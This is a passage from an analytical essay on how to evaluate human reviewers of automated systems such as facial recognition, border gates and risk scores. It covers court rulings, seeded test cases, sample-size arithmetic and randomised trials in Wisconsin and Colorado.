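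The EU Court of Justice considered this system in June 2022 in Case C-817/19, after the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger records. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the matches individually found that at least five out of six people flagged by automated processing had been flagged wrongly.

The court upheld the EU directive on passenger records but interpreted it strictly. It reasoned that the large number of wrong hits did not make the screening unsuitable, because the directive requires a person to review each hit before the unit passes it on. The screening's suitability therefore depends on that review working properly. Governments must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a hit points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for checking that the screening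 does not discriminate. If the reviewer and the machine disagree, the reviewer's conclusion takes priority.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the screening criteria without human intervention. It was concerned that people might be unable to explain why such a system had flagged a particular passenger. The reviewer would then have no explanation to check, and the passenger would find it harder to challenge the result in court.

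This idea of review demands much more than approving a list. The figure of five in six is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because it counts every hit that reviewers rejected as the machine's error, even if the reviewers were wrong. The South Wales logbooks have the same problem. The figure does show that reviewers were not accepting whatever the machine produced.

### When only a rejection needs a reason

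The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for action by immigration officials. In November 2024, Robert Booth reported in the Guardian on redacted manuals and assessments that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests. According to his account of the manuals, an official who rejects a recommendation must give a written explanation and tick boxes to show the reasons, while an official who accepts one only has to click a button and confirm that other records are up to date.

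The Home Office says that IPIC follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning. It also says that the tool helps staff prioritise their work, that a caseworker assesses every recommendation, and that a human remains responsible for each decision. Even if this is all true, the design still encourages staff to accept recommendations. A busy official who is unsure about a case can finish it sooner by agreeing with the tool. Accepting a recommendation takes only a click, while rejecting one leaves a written explanation that a manager may question later.

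There is a reasonable case for requiring people to explain why they reject a tool's verdict. In the face-matching experiments, reviewers often lost accuracy by overturning correct verdicts. Having to write a reason might discourage careless changes, and the reasons could also help the Home Office find faulty rules. Whether the requirement improves decisions depends on how often the tool is right.

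Suppose that officials who can reject a tool's recommendations without giving a reason overturn 10% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, and that requiring a written reason halves both shares. The requirement then raises the accuracy of final decisions from 88.5% to about 92% if the tool is right 95% of the time, but lowers it from 81% to 75.5% if the tool is right 70% of the time. Outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to IPIC unless the Home Office publishes how often its recommendations are right. The Home Office would first have to define a right recommendation, which is less clear for an immigration case than for a comparison of two photographs.

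The Home Office could remove the imbalance by requiring a short reason for every decision. If that took too long, it could ask for reasons for only a random sample of acceptances. At present, the records that the manuals require would not show an auditor why officials had agreed with the tool.

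## What a field evaluation would have to measure

Even if officials gave a reason for every decision, the reasons would not show whether the decisions were right or whether the software would have done better alone. To find out, an agency has to compare the software alone, the official alone, and the two together.

All three must handle the same kind of cases. A passport gate sends officers at the desk the faces it cannot match, so the officers may make more mistakes than the gate even if they are better at comparing faces. Assigning cases at random avoids this problem.

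The agency should judge each arrangement by what officers finally do. An officer may agree with an alert and then let the person go after one question, or doubt the alert and stop the person anyway. The evaluation has to measure how many people officers stop or arrest by mistake, how many they should have stopped but missed, and how long each mistake lasts.

An agency can test the software alone while still letting staff overrule it. The agency records the software's result in every case and works out what would have happened if nobody had overruled it. To test the person alone, the agency hides the software's result. A person cannot be tested alone on a database search, because nobody could look through millions of faces by eye. For these searches, the agency can instead compare forwarding every top-ranked face that scores above a threshold with forwarding only the faces that an operator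 confirms.

### Why arrests and confirmed alerts cannot settle it

Police forces usually report how many arrests their cameras led to. That number depends on who is on the watchlist, how busy the street is and how many officers are free. An operator who approved every alert would produce the most arrests, along with the most mistaken stops. Counting confirmed alerts is no better, because the evaluation should test the judgement of the people who confirm them.

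Crime figures are even less useful for judging the reviewer. Computer Weekly reports that the researchers Yeung and Li criticised evaluations of the early London and South Wales trials. They found no concrete evidence for the National Physical Laboratory's 2019 statement that the technology would help to make London safer, and noted that the Cardiff evaluators could not quantify any effect on crime prevention. Even a proven fall in crime would reflect the whole operation, including the extra officers on the street.

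### Errors that nobody discovers

Officers usually learn who someone is only if they stop them. Suppose an operator reviews 100 alerts, of which 90 are right, and confirms 60 of the right ones and one of the ten wrong ones. The force's records will show that 60 of 61 stops (98%) were correct, but not that the operator let 30 wanted people go. Border records will likewise not show which of the travellers an officer accepted were impostors.

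The decision being tested determines which cases have a known correct answer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Collecting more ordinary cases does not solve it, because the same kinds of answers will be missing. An agency has to create cases with known answers, or go back and check some that nobody questioned.

A **seeded trial** is a test case with a known answer, inserted into ordinary work without the reviewer's knowledge. For a database search, an evaluator could add a volunteer's photograph to the operator's queue. In some trials the database would also hold a photograph of the volunteer, and in others the software would return only lookalikes. Both kinds are necessary, because an operator who rejected every face would score perfectly on the lookalikes. The lookalikes should be people whom the force's own software confuses with the volunteer. The main weakness of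 seeded trials is that they test only what happens on a screen. An evaluator could stage a live alert in the same way, but would have to cancel it before officers approached anyone.

**Volunteers on a watchlist** also test the cameras. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that the Metropolitan Police already keeps a "blue list" containing an officer who works in the area, to check that the system is still working. One known officer is enough to reveal a broken camera, but not to estimate how many people the system misses. PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) reports that the Home Office planned a larger test at Holyhead, with officers and staff volunteers walking through the camera zone. The log the Home Office published has columns for alerts, interventions and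 faces seen, but none for volunteers the system missed.

Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to send 188 actors past its cameras during live deployments in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the threshold then in use, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist (Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*). In the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of the same company's software, the figure was 89%. Different cameras, crowds or software versions might explain the gap, but a force that relied only on the higher figure could be missing far more people than it thought.

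The force resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's announcement that the cameras had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. At the laboratory's rate of one in 5,700, scanning that many faces would have produced about 60 false matches. The force may have used a shorter watchlist or a stricter setting, or the company may have counted differently. The absence of false matches does not show whether the system now finds half of the people on the list or nearly all of them.

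These tests measured the software. To include the human step, the evaluator would have to hide the volunteers' identities from the officers who respond to alerts, and reveal the test only after the officers had decided whether to make a stop. The weakness is that volunteers may walk past normally, while someone avoiding the police may look down or cover their face.

**Covert impostor tests** do the same for a border. A volunteer working with the agency tries to get through with someone else's passport. This tests the gate, the desk officer and any questioning together, but each attempt takes planning and staff, so an agency can run only a few. The result also depends on how closely the volunteer resembles the passport photograph, so the evaluator should choose passports whose photographs look like the volunteer, as a real impostor might.

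**Delayed checks** look for errors in ordinary cases. An agency could take a random sample of accepted travellers and check their identity again, using fingerprints or another record that the original decision did not use. But missed impostors are probably so rare that a random sample would contain none. Sampling more heavily from travellers whose match scores were just above the threshold would help, provided that the evaluator corrects for it. If the agency checks one in ten of these borderline cases and one in 1,000 of the rest, each impostor it finds among the borderline cases represents about ten, and each one it finds among the rest represents about 1,000.

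### Fake threats in airport baggage

Seeded trials have a precedent in airport security. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Typically, between 1% and 4% of bag images include one. A screener who sees a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag image again without the added threat.

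Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first examined how many tests it takes to distinguish a screener's skill from luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. On average, a screener needed 125 tests in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

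Those numbers would be hard to reach at a passport desk. An officer who checked 200 travellers a day, with one seeded trial in every 100, would need 107 working days to complete 214 trials. Face comparisons might need more or fewer trials than X-rays, but a manager should not discipline an officer over a few mistakes.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fake threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fake ones. Seeded trials can therefore distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones and still overstate how many real threats they would catch.

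One reason may be that some fake threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 of these images to 83 screeners from a large European airport. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and poorly aligned threats were easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without the alignment flaws, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. That distortion is small, but a passport photograph with the wrong background or format could make a seeded trial much easier to recognise.

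### Do seeded trials change the reviewer?

Airports also insert fake threats to keep screeners alert, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), where 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in only 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 test trials with feedback helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the test trials. If face matching works the same way, testing officers only with obvious impostors would do little to help them catch close lookalikes.

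Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found a less encouraging result. They added extra targets to a search for simulated tumours, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants, who knew about the added targets, found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. There was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with a target from those without one than under the usual system of two screeners. Only about a dozen people screened images under both systems, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

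This kind of criterion shift may be the more likely outcome for document checks, where Weatherford and colleagues found that feedback did not solve the problem of missed impostors. Seeded trials could also make officers too ready to suspect impostors if they received feedback only about the ones they had missed. In a mammography experiment described in the meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a target. At a border, the equivalent would be holding up more honest travellers, so an agency should also give feedback on seeded honest travellers.

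Seeding also affects what an evaluation can show. If one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor and one case in 100 is a seeded impostor, officers see impostors about 100 times as often as they otherwise would. Their miss rate on seeded cases applies to desks where seeding is in use, and it would probably rise if the agency stopped seeding.

### How many test cases are enough?

If a reviewer misses a share *p* of false matches, the chance of missing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *p* this gives a simple rule:

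95% upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3/n

Reviewers with a perfect score in 30 trials could still have a miss rate of about 10%. It takes 300 trials without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. The table shows how many trials are needed to meet the same standard if reviewers make a few mistakes.

| Misses | Trials needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
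| 3 | about 775 |

An agency should plan for some misses. A team that truly missed only 0.5% of false matches would still have a 78% chance of missing at least one in 300 trials. The rule also applies only to the group tested. Three trials for each of 100 officers would provide some information about their average miss rate, but almost none about the weakest officer's. To show a rate below 1% separately for six demographic groups, the agency would need at least 1,800 trials.

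The same rule applies to any count of zero, provided the evaluator is clear about what was counted. The first deployment at Holyhead raised no alerts among 2,038 faces, so the 95% upper bound on the alert rate is 3/2,038, or about 0.15%. The result is therefore consistent with a false alert rate of up to about one in 680 among similar passengers.

We can't use it to estimate misses, because *n* would then have to be the number of people on the watchlist who walked past, which is unknown and may have been zero.

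Comparing two ways of working takes more cases than testing one. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

Here *p* is the average of the two groups' error rates and *d* is the difference between them. To test whether a new display cuts the share of lookalikes that reviewers accept from 21% to 15%, an agency would need about 660 lookalikes in each group. A seeded trial makes this practical, whereas waiting for real impostors would require 6.6 million travellers in each group if one traveller in 10,000 were an impostor.

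### Deciding who gets the aid

To learn how the machine's verdict affects decisions, an agency can show it in some cases and hide it in others. The choice should be random, because officers who could choose would probably ask for help with the hardest faces. The agency can randomise by case, officer, shift or site.

| Unit | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The same officers work in both groups under the same conditions | Officers carry over what they learn from the aid |
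| Officer | Each officer works in one way throughout | Officers vary widely, so the trial needs many of them |
| Shift | A whole team uses one setting at a time | The same officers work on both kinds of shift |
| Site | Officers in the two groups rarely meet | There are few sites, and their crowds differ |

Officers who sometimes see the software's verdict may behave differently when they don't. They may learn which kinds of face the software confuses, or become more likely to answer "same" after a run of confirmed matches. Either change would contaminate the control group, which is supposed to show how officers work without the aid. If the aid cut errors by eight percentage points and officers carried half of that improvement into their unaided cases, the trial would measure a difference of only four points. By the formula above, detecting half the difference takes about four times as many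 cases.

Randomising by officer, shift or site reduces contamination, but each case adds less information because decisions within a group resemble each other. The trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many cases, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* measures how alike the decisions within a group are. With 50 cases per shift and an *r* of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the trial would need about 2,280 lookalikes instead of 660. If an agency has only two airports and randomises by airport, it can't tell whether a difference came from the aid or the airport, however many cases it collects.

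### A judge and a risk score

Researchers have already run trials of this kind on other public decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports one from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from age and criminal history, estimated the risk that each person would miss court or commit a new crime, and came with a recommendation.

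Staff numbered the cases in order of arrival and gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the last digit was even. The analysis covered 1,891 people, whom the researchers followed for a year. The table uses the researchers' counts of missed court dates.

| Outcome | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signed promise, did not miss court | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |
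| Signed promise, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge made almost the same decisions either way. It is harder to tell whether they were equally good, because nobody can know how the people who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to compare the two groups without that information.

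Because the case number decided who was in which group, both groups should contain the same share of people who would have attended court if released on a signed promise. With the score, the share the judge correctly released was 0.6 percentage points lower, so the share who had to pay bail unnecessarily must have been 0.6 points higher, although nobody can identify those people. The share who were released and then missed court was also 0.2 points higher. On these raw counts, the total error rate rose by about 0.8 points, a difference chance could easily have produced. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also found no significant improvement.

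The judge followed the recommendation slightly more often with the printout (75.5% of cases) than without it (69.9%). An agency that measured only agreement might have concluded that the aid was working.

The researchers could also compare the judge with the score alone, even though a judge decided every case. They knew what the score recommended in each case, and they lacked the outcome needed to check that recommendation only in some of the cases where it disagreed with the judge. They calculated a range for the score's error rate by assuming the best and then the worst about those missing outcomes. The score alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often.

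The data were preliminary and came from one county. The findings also depend on the assumption that the judge did not learn from the printouts in a way that affected other cases. To make that assumption more plausible, the researchers included only each person's first arrest in the study period. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the wider research on courts and concluded that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

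### Social workers and a risk score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more positive result from a trial in child protection. The trial took place in a Colorado county where teams of about six social workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm used the family's records to estimate how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. It did not use the new allegation, which the workers read themselves.

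The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. The researchers randomised by household, so a family reported again stayed in the same group. This let them measure the effect of having the score available over many months. A parallel study elsewhere assigned the tool by team and day, so the same family could move between groups.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, which did not depend on whether the team had investigated. Among the 3,431 children referred in the first year, those whose teams could see the score had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 6% to about 51%. The share of families that teams investigated did not change, so the teams seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate rather than investigated more of them.

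The researchers checked for contamination in two ways. Children in the control group did no worse on days when more of the other families had scores, so the aid did not seem to draw attention away from them. The benefit also did not shrink over the trial, which it might have done if workers had applied what they learned from the scores to every family.

Some of the findings are less secure. The researchers chose the first-year sample after writing their original plan, although the main result held in the full sample. They also report smaller gaps between groups of children, but only about 140 children in the hospital sample were recorded as Black. They estimate that teams with the score did at least as well as the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate is imprecise, partly because no families were assigned to the algorithm alone.

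### What carries over to faces

The study designs apply to policing and border control better than the results do. The social workers had information about the new allegation that the algorithm lacked, so each could contribute something to the decision. A reviewer comparing two photographs usually works from the same images as the software. The child protection result therefore applies better to an officer who can question a traveller than to an operator looking at a screen.

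The method for comparing the judge's errors also works in reverse for police. Police can confirm who someone is only if officers stop them, whereas the court saw how people behaved only if the judge released them. Suppose a force shows operators the similarity score for 1,000 randomly chosen alerts and hides it for another 1,000. Officers correctly stop 880 wanted people with the score and 830 without it. Both groups should contain about the same number of wanted people, so hiding the score caused officers to miss about 50 more, give or take about 30. The force can estimate this without identifying the people operators dismissed. It still doesn't know how many wanted people officers missed in total, and the method can't detect those the camera failed to flag.

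Identity is easier to measure than the outcomes in the two trials, because it is already fixed when the officer decides. Fingerprints can often establish it in minutes, while the researchers had to wait months for court and hospital records. The difficulty is that impostors are rare, perhaps fewer than one in 1,000 travellers, whereas about a quarter of people in the Wisconsin trial missed court.

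Both trials also counted every case in the group it was randomly assigned to, even when staff may have ignored the aid. A police evaluation should do the same. If it left out alerts that officers were too busy to examine, it would measure only how review works when officers have time for it.

### What to log

An agency can collect most of the necessary information during ordinary work. Each record should also show the software version, the threshold, whether the case was a seeded trial and which version of the display the reviewer saw.

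| What to log | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Machine's score | What the software would have done alone, at this or another threshold |
| Reviewer's first judgement, before seeing the verdict | How accurate the person is alone |
| Reviewer's final judgement | Whether the verdict corrected or misled the person |
| Time taken | Whether reviewers approve cases too quickly to have compared the faces |
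| Reason for overruling | Whether the reviewer used information that the software lacked |
| Action | Whether the judgement led to a stop, an arrest, a refusal or nothing |
| Later truth, and how the agency learned it | Which decisions were right, and which remain unknown |
| Demographic group | Whether errors fall more heavily on some people |

A field evaluation has to record whether each alert identified the right person, with "unknown" as a separate answer so that dismissed alerts do not automatically count as false. It should also record how each known answer was established, because a fingerprint match is stronger evidence than a second officer's opinion of the same photograph.

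Demographic information is useful only if it covers correct decisions and misses as well as false alarms. According to PublicTechnology, the plan for the Holyhead pilot was to keep anonymised demographic data when the system raised a false alert. That would show who the software had wrongly flagged, but not how many people from each group had walked past it.

To assess fairness, a field evaluation would also have to count misses, because a log of false alerts alone can't show whether the software identifies some groups better than others. In both Essex tests, the software was better at identifying Black men than any other group, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge test but not in the laboratory's.

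These records contain sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong. An agency can limit the intrusion by deleting most images quickly, keeping scores and outcomes without names, and retaining full records only for a random sample and for disputed cases. If it deletes everything immediately, nobody can check its decisions later.

### Withholding an aid and planting false cases

In the Colorado trial, children in the control group had more injuries. The trial was still defensible because nobody knew beforehand whether the score would help, and the control families received the county's usual service. The county gave workers scores for every family once the trial ended. An agency should decide in advance what evidence of harm would stop a trial early.

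Hiding a very accurate machine's verdict from border officers is harder to justify, because they would probably stop more honest travellers and admit more impostors. The agency can avoid this by asking the officer for a first judgement and then showing the verdict before anyone acts. Every traveller still benefits from the aid, and the agency learns how well the officer does without it. The measurement is imperfect because an officer who expects help may look less carefully the first time.

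Seeded trials mislead reviewers about individual cases, but reviewers can still know that the trials take place. The airport screeners knew that their employer used fake threats to monitor them. Chen and Howe told their participants about the insertions because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Officers should know that some cases are tests, how often the tests occur and what managers will do with the scores. The test photographs should come from people who agreed to their use.

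The public needs stronger protection than the reviewers. An evaluator should never attach a false verdict to a real traveller or let a staged alert lead to a stop. Random checks of travellers whom officers have already accepted are also intrusive, because they delay people whom nobody suspects. These checks should be short, and the selection should be random, because letting officers choose whom to check could bring back the bias that the evaluation is meant to detect.

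### Which results should change the human step

An agency should write down its decision rules before it sees any results. Otherwise it can conclude that the software is accurate if reviewers rarely overrule it, or that the reviewers are vigilant if they often do.

A field evaluation mainly has to compare the harm that reviewers prevent with the harm they cause. In the earlier example of a machine whose "same" verdicts were 99% right, reviewers rejected 60% of false matches and 10% of true ones, so review broke even if a false match was 16.5 times as bad as a missed match. If those percentages came from seeded trials with 400 false matches and 400 true ones, the real break-even figure could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 11 to 23. An agency that considers a false match 30 times as bad should keep the review, and one that considers it five times as bad should stop letting reviewers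 reject matches by eye. An agency that puts it at 15 needs more trials, because 15 falls within that range.

Other results call for changes in how people work. If reviewers' first judgements catch many false matches but their final ones do not, the machine's verdict is misleading them, and the agency should stop showing it to reviewers who are supposed to check independently. If reviewers improve decisions only when they have extra information, such as a document or an answer to a question, the agency should let them overrule the machine only in those cases. If they catch far fewer false matches in one group than in others, the agency should raise the match threshold or require fingerprints for everyone until the gap closes.

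If reviewers accept nearly all the seeded false matches, the review offers almost no protection. The agency should then stop presenting it as a safeguard and require independent evidence before an arrest or a refusal of entry. It can drop the human face comparison only if the machine's own errors are acceptable and the law allows it, and even then it should keep someone who can hear a complaint and reverse a mistake. If neither the machine alone nor the machine with a reviewer meets the agency's standard, the agency should stop using the system for that purpose.
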